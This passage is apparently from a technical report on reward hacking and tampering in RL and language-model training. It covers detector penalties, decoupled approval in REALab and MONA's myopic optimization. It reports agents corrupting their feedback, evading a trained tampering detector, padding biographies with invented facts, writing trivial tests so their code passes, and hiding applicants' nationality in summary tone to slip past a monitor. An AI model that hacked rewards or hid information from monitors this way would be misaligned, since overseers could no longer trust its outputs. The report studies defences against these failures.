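| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
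| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GLM 5.1 as judge | 67% | 4.2% | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A penalty of 1 is too small for the probe at all three thresholds and borderline for the two judges, which is consistent with how often these penalties failed. The table gives no reason to prefer GLM 5.1 to Qwen3 235B, yet models trained with penalties from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those penalized by Qwen3 235B. Training against a detector can teach a model to conceal its hacking, so error rates measured before training may not hold. For this reason, Wong and colleagues recommend more capable judges, and screening instead of penalties when the detector is a probe. Screening with a probe did not prevent all hacking, and screening with a judge brought no benefit.

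### The size and shape of the penalty

Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty, trying 0.5, 1 and 2 times the task reward (1.5, 3 and 6 points). With a *thresholded* penalty, an answer loses the full amount if the detector's score is above a cutoff and nothing otherwise. With a *proportional* penalty, it loses the full amount multiplied by the score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the cutoff is 0.48 and an honest answer has a score of 0.4. At 2 times the task reward, the answer loses nothing under the thresholded penalty, but under the proportional one it loses 2.4 of the 3 points it can earn by solving the problem.

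Penalties of half the task reward did not reduce hacking at all, and neither did detectors that rarely flagged anything. Larger penalties and more sensitive detectors suppressed hacking better, as the condition predicts.

The largest proportional penalty caused a different failure, in which the model ended up giving only wrong answers. This happened in 40% of the runs with that penalty. Almost every answer lost some points, and the average deduction was close to the reward for solving the problem. A few useless answers happened to get low scores from the detector, so they earned more than serious attempts that failed, and training reinforced them. Only 12 of the 670 training runs overall collapsed like this, and two of those had another cause.

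The condition for p gives only a lower limit, but this failure suggests an upper one. If the detector never flags useless answers, an honest attempt beats a useless answer only when q − fp is above 0, so p must be below q/f. For the probe at its standard threshold, p would have to be between 1.9 and 2.1 when q = 0.2, and between 1.6 and 3.6 when q = 0.35. An oracle with purely random errors has no such upper limit, because it flags useless answers as often as honest attempts.

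### Easier problems

A designer who can't improve the detector may be able to raise q by choosing easier problems. Wong and colleagues replaced the standard training problems with an easier set. At the start of training, the model could solve 49% of the easier problems, compared with about 20% of the standard ones. Without any detector, the model learned to hack in 60% of runs on the easier set, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference.

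Without a penalty, hacking gets more reward than honest work whenever q is below 1, so the simplified model can't explain this result. The way GRPO compares answers probably explains it. If one answer in a group of 16 is a hack and three others solve the problem, the hack gets an advantage of about +1.7. If eight others solve it, the hack gets only about +0.9, and the eight correct answers also reinforce honest work.

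### Medical advice and biographies

In two further tasks in the paper, the model exploits a badly chosen reward without tampering with anything. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions. Each question ends with the patient's suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with a doctor's earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The hack is to always agree with the patient, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

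In the other task, the model writes one-paragraph biographies of famous people and earns points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counted twice. Without a detector, the model learned to fill the paragraph with invented facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 before training to 0.96, while the share of its claims supported by a Wikipedia extract fell from 23% to 11%.

The researchers first tried ordinary thresholded penalties. These did little or nothing in three of the four combinations of task and detector, and the judge reduced sycophancy only partly. They then lowered the thresholds, used easier problems, replaced penalties with screening for the probes, and used a stronger judge where it helped. With these changes, the results relative to training without a detector were:

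| Task | Detector | Change in hacking, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | −22.4 |
| Medical advice | Judge | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 |

On the medical task, both detectors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Using the judge didn't lower the quality of the advice, but using the probe lowered it by 1.2 points. With its new threshold, the probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of the other answers, up from 10%.

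Using easier questions directly changed the incentive on this task. At first, the model answered about 25% of the hard questions correctly, so an honest answer earned an average reward of about 0.25, while agreeing with a wrong suggestion could earn 0.5. It answered about 56% of the easier questions correctly, so honesty earned slightly more than agreeing, even without a detector.

The probe for biographies had detected 68% of hallucinated answers in advance, but it detected only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. Easier subjects and screening each made its results slightly worse.

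## Approvers that judge an action apart from its effects

A penalty on the gap between observed and true reward applies only after tampering has created the gap. A designer who knows what the agent should do can use that knowledge earlier, by having a person or program, called the *approver*, score each action by how good it seems. In the diamond game, for example, an approver who knows the rules can give a low score to the step that flips the rock parameter, which penalizes the tampering before it produces any reward.

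Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014 and called them approval-directed. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The rating already accounts for the action's later consequences, so the agent doesn't add up future rewards and optimizes only one step at a time. The designer can train such an agent with an ordinary RL algorithm by replacing reward with approval and setting the discount factor γ to 0. The agent then gains nothing by preparing for tampering that would raise its approval ratings later.

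Following an argument by Abram Demski, Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* why approval might also protect the overseer. An agent that maximizes the rating it will eventually get could do so by brainwashing the overseer. If the overseer instead judges the plan before the agent acts, brainwashing gets a low score, and the agent chooses something else.

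### When an action changes its own score

This protection depends on the score reaching the learning algorithm unchanged, and in most RL systems the score arrives after the action. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of a personal assistant whose user occasionally rates it. The system writes the ratings to a file and trains the assistant on them. If the assistant overwrites the file with the highest rating, the user's disapproval never reaches the training process. A short optimization horizon doesn't prevent this, because overwriting the file can take a single action.

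Suppose that honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but successful tampering adds 5 to the feedback. Tampering that always succeeds would then score 5, and tampering that succeeds a quarter of the time would average 1.25, so both would score higher than honest work. To deter tampering that always succeeds, the approver would have to score it below −4. The approver therefore has to know how much the agent could gain, just as a designer does when choosing the size of a penalty.

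*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a safe but impractical solution. The agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before carrying it out, so the action can't affect its own score. Most of the paper's agents trained for about 100 million steps. At one second per answer, a supervisor who never took a break would need more than three years to score one agent's actions.

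### Queries, true feedback and observed feedback

Their alternative is to separate the action that the agent carries out from the action that the approver scores. To describe this, they use the *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*, which Kumar and colleagues developed together with REALab. Each time step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the approver a query k.
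2. The approver answers with the true feedback, δ(s, k).
3. The action leads to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback, c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

The designer chooses the feedback function δ, but the corruption function c is part of the environment. The process also has a true reward function, which is used only to evaluate the agent. If the query is always the action just taken and δ is the true reward, the result is ordinary RL with a reward the agent can corrupt. With approval feedback, the query is some action the agent could take in state s, and δ is higher for actions the approver prefers.

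In the older corrupt-reward process, the corruption depends on the state and the true reward. Here it also depends on the query, so the process can represent tampering that changes the answers to some queries but not others.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues call their method decoupled approval. In the version for policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the algorithm draws the action a and the query k separately from the same policy. The agent carries out a, but the update applies to k:

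θ ← θ + α · c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) · ∇ log π(k | s)

θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the size of the update, and the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. The two draws sometimes give the same action by chance, which does no harm as long as neither draw depends on the other.

In the example with an added 5, suppose the policy has one parameter, z, which rises as honest work becomes more likely, and currently tampers half the time. The four combinations of action and query are then equally likely. Leaving out α, they change z as follows:

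| Carried out | Asked about | True feedback | Observed feedback | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 1 | 6 | +3 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

The average change is +0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on the feedback. If the query always matched the action, only the rows with a change of +0.5 and −2.5 could occur, and the average would be −1, so training would favour tampering.

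More generally, if the policy tampers with probability τ, queries about honest work receive 1 + 5τ on average and queries about tampering receive 5τ. Honest work receives 1 more on average, regardless of how often the agent tampers or how much tampering adds.

The approver therefore doesn't need to know how much the agent could gain, or even to recognize tampering as such. Uesato and colleagues call an approver without this knowledge *tampering-agnostic*. Shah points out that the user in the file example only has to notice that rewriting the file wouldn't help the assistant do its job, not that it would corrupt the training.

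The cancellation happens only on average, so the method makes training noisier. The changes in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.95, compared with 0.25 if tampering added nothing. Training would need about 60 times as many samples to estimate the direction of the update equally well. The extra noise shrinks as tampering becomes rarer.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume *additive, query-independent* corruption, which means that each state s′ adds a fixed amount to the feedback, whatever the query:

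c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

Under this assumption, Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update from decoupled policy gradients equals the expected update from true approval. The added amount has no effect on the expected update because it doesn't depend on the query and the average of ∇ log π(k | s) over all queries is zero. That average is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. They also prove that the expected update never lowers the expected approval for a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, like the one in the example.

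These results concern single updates. Concluding that training reaches the best policy requires further assumptions about how expected approval depends on the parameters, and those assumptions don't generally hold for neural networks.

For Q-learning, there is a proof of convergence. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the score for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a finite number of states and actions, and some conditions on the learning rate, the decoupled version makes the following expression converge to zero with probability one:

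(Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′)) − (δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′))

Each estimate may be too high, but the difference between any two becomes correct. In the example, the estimate for honest work ends up 1 above the estimate for tampering.

Decoupling the two draws isn't enough for Q-learning. Uesato and colleagues tested a small case where the desired action has an approval of 1 and the corrupting action has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. With independent draws and no other change, the estimates ranked the corrupting action higher at almost every step, because the policy changes during training. When the estimates rank tampering higher, the agent tampers more often and also asks about tampering more often, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated feedback.

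The correction divides the learning rate for each query by the probability of asking it, so rare queries lead to larger updates. Over 100 runs with random starting estimates, the corrected algorithm favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without the correction this happened in 15% of runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

Uesato and colleagues also tried policy gradients in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. They counted a run as successful if the agent's true return was more than 80% of the approver's. Decoupled approval succeeded in all 1,000 environments and ordinary approval in 35%.

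### Tampering that raises only its own score

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an agent can take a *self-aggrandizing* action, their term for one that raises the feedback specifically for queries about that action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good for them. The user would then rate persuasion higher and everything else the same as before.

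How much this matters depends on how often the agent already tampers. With the same true approvals of 1 and 0, four kinds of corruption give these averages:

| Effect of tampering on the feedback | Average for honest work | Average for tampering | Training favours honest work if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to every answer | 1 + 5τ | 5τ | always |
| Replaces every answer with 5 | 1 + 4τ | 5τ | τ is below 1 |
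| Swaps the two answers | 1 − τ | τ | τ is below 0.5 |
| Adds 5 only to answers about tampering | 1 | 5τ | τ is below 0.2 |

Under self-aggrandizing corruption, an agent that tampers 10% of the time receives an average of 0.5 for queries about tampering and 1 for queries about honest work, so training makes tampering rarer. If it starts out tampering 30% of the time, the averages are 1.5 and 1, and training makes tampering more common. If tampering added 50 instead of 5, this would happen at any starting rate above 2%. Decoupling still helps, because with coupled feedback tampering would score 5 and honest work 1 even if the agent rarely tampered. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of the guarantees could hold as long as self-aggrandizing actions remain unlikely, but they leave the proof to future work.

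The table assumes that the corruption lasts for one step. If one act of tampering swapped the answers permanently, all later feedback would be wrong and the agent would learn to prefer tampering.

### The REALab experiments

In REALab, the agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks, the base block and the offset block. The feedback provider writes each number by placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Moving the offset block corrupts the feedback for one step, until the provider writes the next number, while moving the base block corrupts all later feedback in the episode.

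Uesato and colleagues used a task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The results after training were:

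| Feedback | Algorithm | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, through the blocks | Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward with a detector penalty, through the blocks | Standard RL | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, through the blocks | Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, through the blocks | Decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Approval, through the blocks | Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
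| Approval, through the blocks | Policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval, through the blocks | Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward, through a secure channel | Standard RL | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate measures accidental contact. Decoupled policy gradients had the same rate. Most of the improvement over standard RL came from approval and the one-step horizon, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18% even without decoupling. The agents without decoupling collected apples until they came close to a block, then picked it up or threw it. Decoupling removed much of this tampering.

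The figures are averages over only two training runs per algorithm. The tampering rate varied between runs by about 20% for standard RL but by less than 3% for the other algorithms, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns varied by up to 1 point, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is meaningless.

The penalty failed. The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering from labelled examples, subtracted a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 0.5. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Decoupled approval gives an agent no incentive to tamper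 even if it finds an undetected way to do so, so Uesato and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

A constant shift in the feedback doesn't harm decoupled approval, but it can harm methods that use other kinds of feedback. When the researchers sent the number of the action to imitate through the blocks, a shift made the agent copy the wrong action. One imitation method's return fell to about half of its return with a secure channel, and the other's fell to about a quarter.

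REALab is an easier test than many real settings. Kumar and colleagues note that the blocks can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only, so the experiments provide little evidence about lasting self-aggrandizing tampering. The agent can also complete the task without touching a block. When the blocks stood too far from the apples, some agents never discovered that they could tamper, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat REALab as a minimum test. They consider failure a strong warning but don't take success as much of a guarantee.

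### Where the approval came from

No human scored any actions in these experiments. Uesato and colleagues first trained the agent with the secure channel on the true reward. Its network estimates the return that the agent can expect after each action, and they defined the approval of an action as its estimate minus the average over all actions:

δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − average of Q(s, ·)

An action that leads to more apples than average gets a positive score, and one that wastes time gets a negative score. Moving a block gets no special penalty.

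The designer's knowledge of the true reward enters the experiments through this network. A designer who had the network could instead use the agent it came from, which had the highest return in the table. The experiments therefore test whether accurate approval still works when sent through a channel that the agent can corrupt, but not whether a person could provide such approval.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. An approver trained on the task reward alone often tampered, and so did the agents that learned from it. The researchers therefore trained the approver with a penalty for tampering, which they calculated from the true and observed rewards. Approval agents that learned from this approver tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard RL. These agents received the oracle's penalty only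 through the approver's scores. Uesato and colleagues caution that the penalty may just have made tampering harder to discover.

### Mistaken approval and irreversible tampering

Decoupling corrects for changes to the approver's message but not for errors in the approver's judgement. If the approver mistakenly gives tampering a 2 and honest work a 1, decoupled training will favour tampering, as the theorems imply. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how such errors could arise. A tired overseer may quickly approve plans that have fluent explanations, and training on that approval can reinforce the conditions that weaken the overseer's judgement.

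Decoupling also makes the work harder for the approver, who has to imagine the results of actions the agent didn't take. People can judge "go to the kitchen" more easily than a small movement of one motor, so Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger actions. But a larger action can contain a whole tampering plan, which a one-step horizon would not prevent. Calculating approval from simulated outcomes would spare the approver this work, but in *MONA* (2025) it let reward hacking return.

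A human also can't score every option that a capable AI considers. Byrnes estimates that this would take billions or trillions of judgements, so a learned model would have to replace the person. The agent might then act on the model's mistakes. The REALab approver was also a learned model, but its training had used the true reward.

Shah points out a different limitation. The agent must tamper at least once before training can discourage it. In REALab this does little damage, because each new episode puts the blocks back. Outside a simulator, there may be no way to undo the tampering. The agent can still learn to stop in time if each act has a small effect, but not if a single act rewrites the reward program. Shah thinks removing the incentive could prevent even the first act of tampering in a future system that reasons about its actions in advance instead of learning mainly by trial and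 error.

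## Approvers that judge long-term consequences

An agent with a one-step horizon gains nothing by preparing for either a hack or honest work. It learns to prepare only if the approver's score reflects what each action is likely to lead to. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method and tested it in *MONA*, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training credits an action only with the score it receives at that step, while the approval is non-myopic because the approver considers the action's likely later effects.

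The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an undesired plan earns a high return through two or more steps, none of which would be enough on its own. For example, an agent might cover a camera and later do something the camera would have recorded. Decoupled approval instead addresses actions that can change the feedback sent at the same step.

### What training maximizes

In state sᵢ, ordinary RL favours the action aᵢ with the highest expected value of

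r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the episode. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the approver's forecast of how much the action will help later. The approver must make this forecast without observing the action's consequences. In practice, the researchers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward, and then apply a standard RL update.

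Suppose that a preparatory act loses the agent 1 point now and lets it collect 10 extra points later through a hack. Without discounting, ordinary RL credits the act with 9 points. Under MONA, an approver who sees no use in the act gives it 0, even without knowing that a hack is coming. The act's total is then −1, so the agent does better by doing nothing. If an honest preparatory act also loses the agent 1 point but the approver expects it to be worth 5, its total is 4 and training reinforces it.

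The paper compares this with training against a detector. In its example, an agent learns to make money by emailing ransomware while a scanner checks its outgoing code. If the designer penalizes whatever the scanner detects, ordinary RL could teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to compress the code unless compressed code looks more useful to the approver.

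Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* states the difference in terms of control incentives. For an agent that chooses action aᵢ in an episode of T steps:

- An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state sᵢ, …, s_T and every reward rᵢ, …, r_T.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, the immediate reward rᵢ and the approval Aᵢ, but not over any later state or reward.

In the theorem, sᵢ is the state that the action brings about. The proof uses the known result that, in a causal diagram, an agent has a control incentive over a variable exactly when its action can affect the variable and the variable can affect what training maximizes. In ordinary RL, every later state affects some reward that counts towards the return. In MONA, later rewards don't count when training credits the current action, so the states that lead to those rewards don't count either.

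The agent has a control incentive over the approval, so it could still gain by making a human approver believe an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model might carry out a multi-step hack because of goals it acquired some other way.

### Camera Dropbox

The simplest test of MONA is Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a 2015 blog post by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves on a board of four by four cells and can push two boxes. There is a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards it. The designer wants exactly one box in the hole. The rules are:

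- Each box that enters the hole earns 1.
- Each step costs 0.01.
- The episode ends when a box enters the hole in view of the camera, or after 50 steps.

The true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for any later one. The camera normally makes a second delivery impossible by ending the episode. But the agent can push one box into the bottom row, where it blocks the view, then deliver the other box and finally push the blocking box into the hole as well. If the honest plan takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the returns are as follows, counting the step cost in both:

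| Plan | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one box | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Block the camera and deliver both boxes | 1.80 | −0.20 |

An ordinary agent learns to block the camera because the second box adds 1 to the return, while even a full 50-step episode subtracts only 0.50. Blocking the view gives no reward by itself but leads to reward many steps later, as does flipping the rock parameter in the diamond game.

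### The exact approver

To build an approver for this game, the researchers computed the best policy under the true reward, which delivers only one box. The approver then scores each action by the return that this policy would collect if it took over afterwards. Lindner, one of the researchers, explains in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that this return uses the observed reward, including its flaw. The approver still gives no credit for a second box, because that policy would never deliver one.

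Suppose the desired policy needs 8 more steps to finish. A move that brings the agent one step closer gives a reward of −0.01 and is followed by a return of 0.93, for a total of 0.92. If the agent instead pushes a box in front of the camera and the desired policy then needs 9 steps, the total is −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. The approver scores this move lower because it adds steps, as it would any other detour, and applies no separate penalty for blocking the camera.

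However, the agent still receives the flawed immediate reward. If the camera were already blocked, with one box delivered and the other next to the hole, a MONA agent would push the second box in too, because this single step earns 1. In the experiments no box starts on the edge of the board, so the agent would first have to block the camera itself. *MONA* acknowledges that an agent could get into such a position by accident and then exploit it.

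What the agent learns under MONA depends on the policy behind the forecasts. The researchers prove that if this policy is optimal for a given reward, MONA also produces an optimal policy for that reward. If the forecasts came from a policy optimal for the *observed* reward, the agent would learn to block the camera, as an ordinary agent does.

### Longer horizons and noisier forecasts

The researchers also tried horizons between one step and the full episode. With a longer horizon, the agent counts the actual rewards within the horizon and relies on the approver for what comes after. With the exact approver and a horizon of one, the agent delivered a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to hack, first from the starting positions where hacking brings reward soonest, and at long enough horizons it always hacked.

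An exact approver is unrealistic, so the researchers also added random noise to the forecasts. The noise had a standard deviation of up to at least 0.9, almost the value of a box. In the example above, the forecasts for a useful move and for blocking the camera differ by 0.02. If the noise in each forecast is independent, an approver this noisy would prefer the wrong move 49% of the time.

A one-step agent often fails at the task when the approver's forecasts are noisy. A longer horizon helps because it includes the reward for delivering a box, so the agent depends less on the forecasts. Lindner told Filan that with noisy forecasts, horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour. More noise raises the shortest horizon at which the agent can do the task but hardly changes the horizon at which hacking starts, so the safe range narrows.

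Very noisy approval can be worse for safety than no approval. Without approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they hacked less than agents with a very noisy approver. Lindner was surprised by how little harm the noise did overall, but considers random noise a fairly benign kind of error. A systematic bias that favoured preparations for a hack would be more dangerous, and the experiments did not include one.

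The limit on how long the horizon can be before hacking appears also depends on the length of the hack. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the limit was higher when it needed more. A designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate this limit, so the researchers recommend a cautious estimate.

These results come from an algorithm that computes the best policy from the rules of the game. The researchers also trained neural networks by trial and error, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Averaged over ten runs, ordinary training led to blocking the camera and MONA led to delivering one box. They then applied MONA to an agent that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering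 the hack.

A shorter horizon is not always safer or less capable, though. The researchers constructed a small example with two paths, and Lindner gave Filan rewards for it from memory:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of one takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1. With a horizon of two, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which is a disaster. With a horizon of three, it takes the upper path again. Because of examples like this one, the researchers could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks. Lindner said they found no assumptions they were happy with that would guarantee this.

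### Writing tests and judging loans

In two further experiments, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the second step's score also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to solve it. A separate copy of the model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The reward for the code is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. This imitates a designer who depends on the agent to help evaluate the agent's own work. The model was already too good at the task for training to improve it, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

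After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its solution returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to solutions that return a constant. Its observed reward was higher than the MONA agent's, so the designer could not have noticed the problem from the training scores. The researchers had kept a separate set of 10 to 20 good tests for each problem, and on these the ordinary agent did badly while the MONA agent kept improving. This happened across ten runs of each method.

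The incentive arises partly because the score for the tests counts only a tenth as much as the score for the code. If weaker tests lower the test score from 1 to 0.5, the ordinary agent loses 0.05. If they also raise the share of tests passed from 0.6 to 1, it gains 0.4. A MONA agent gets no credit at the first step for passing more tests later, so it has no reason to accept the loss.

Filan pointed out a weakness in this explanation. A trivial test can be correct, so an approver that looked only at correctness would score it as highly as a good one, and the MONA agent would have no reason to avoid it. Lindner replied that the model that scores the tests probably prefers thorough ones to some extent, even though its instructions mention only validity and correctness. The team did not test an approver that judged correctness alone. Lindner expects the agent would still write reasonable tests,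 because it does so before training and nothing in training would discourage it. MONA would then only be preserving good behaviour the agent already had.

In the loan task, the model summarizes an application for a $5,000 loan, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the rewarded decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The rewarded decision matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The intended behaviour is to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalizes any summary that refers to it. The rewarded decision earns 1 and the other earns −1, so an agent that decides by cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

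The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, which should be impossible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. To find out how, the researchers switched only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed close to 0.4. The ordinary agent had hidden each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

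The penalty apparently didn't cause this behavior. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

### From forecasts to observed outcomes

MONA's protection depends on how the approver arrives at its forecasts. *MONA* lists six ways to produce them, roughly from safest to least safe:

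| The approver scores an action by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicting how the overseer would finish the task from there | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicting how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asking a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
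| Letting the overseer finish the task, in a simulator or for real, and using the resulting reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Letting the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Letting the agent finish the task for real | The method is the same as ordinary RL |

The researchers expect that having the approver predict an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they used this method in their two main language-model experiments. People can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out, so this approver allows the agent more freedom than an approver that imagines finishing the task itself.

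One experiment in the loan task tested an approver that depends on outcomes. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, read it and made the decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent still learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants, even though it couldn't arrange a secret code with a later version of itself. The tone influenced the frozen model to make the decisions that earned the most reward. Switching the nationalities again changed the results. The two-step hack had become a one-step hack, because the agent now received the reward for it as approval for the summary.

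The exact approver in Camera Dropbox also calculates outcomes under a fixed policy, but the hack did not return there, because the desired policy delivers one box however the agent arranges the others. In contrast, the agent could lead the frozen loan model to complete the hack. A designer who bases approval on another agent's results therefore needs to know that the trained agent cannot lead that other agent to hack.

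An approver's forecast can reintroduce reward hacking even if nobody carries out the plan. Filan raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020, in which an AI is writing a book and an approver scores the first paragraph by imagining the rest. The finished book would be pro-AI propaganda, but the approver expects to like it, or expects it to sell, and so gives the paragraph a high score. Lindner agreed that such a plan could be optimal under MONA but considered it unlikely that training would find it. Training improves a model in small steps, and the early steps towards such a plan would normally look odd to the approver and get low scores.

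Filan answered with a story in which every small step is rewarded. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves its approver slightly dazed and happy. The approver imagines approving of the results later, and therefore approves now. The AI then learns to make the chemical a little stronger each time. Lindner had no argument against this story and said the question is how often setting up a hack also happens to look good in the short term.

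In Filan's analysis, an approver is safe if it doesn't foresee the high reward, or if it foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it. It is dangerous if it foresees the reward but not the method. Lindner accepted this and thought the dangerous case less likely than the other two, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. Similarly, if an agent sets up a company to maximize profit, an approver may correctly predict that profits will rise without being able to predict what the company will do to raise them. Lindner had no general solution and described avoiding such leaks as the key problem in designing the approval.

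### A learned approver

Outside a toy environment, nobody can compute the approver's forecasts from the desired policy, so a designer would have to learn them from data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, built such an approver from two simple classifiers. Given the time step, the state and the action, one estimates the probability that the episode will end in the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it will end in a hack. The approval is the difference between them. The results of the best version, next to two earlier runs, were:

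| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the exact approver | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary RL and the exact approver come from data that the original team released, so they confirm the original results but are not a replication. Only the learned approver's result comes from new training.

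The two zeros in the table mean different things. The agent with the exact approver learned the task and did not hack, while the agent with the learned approver mostly failed to do anything useful. Its average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.50 for an agent that never delivers a box over 50 steps. Hacking requires blocking the camera and then delivering two boxes, which is harder than delivering one, so an agent that rarely manages one delivery would hardly ever hack under any approver.

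Short training may explain much of the failure. The original runs were about 650 times as long, and Heath's longest run had only 3,072 steps. Most configurations were also run only once, so chance could have greatly affected the results. With more training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or learn to exploit errors in the classifiers. Heath acknowledges these limits and also suggests that the classifiers may be too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad.

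Training a classifier to predict hacking requires someone to supply examples of hacking. The design therefore loses MONA's main attraction, which is that the approver doesn't need to know what the hack looks like. A classifier trained only on whether actions seem useful would be closer to the original idea.

### What the method gives up

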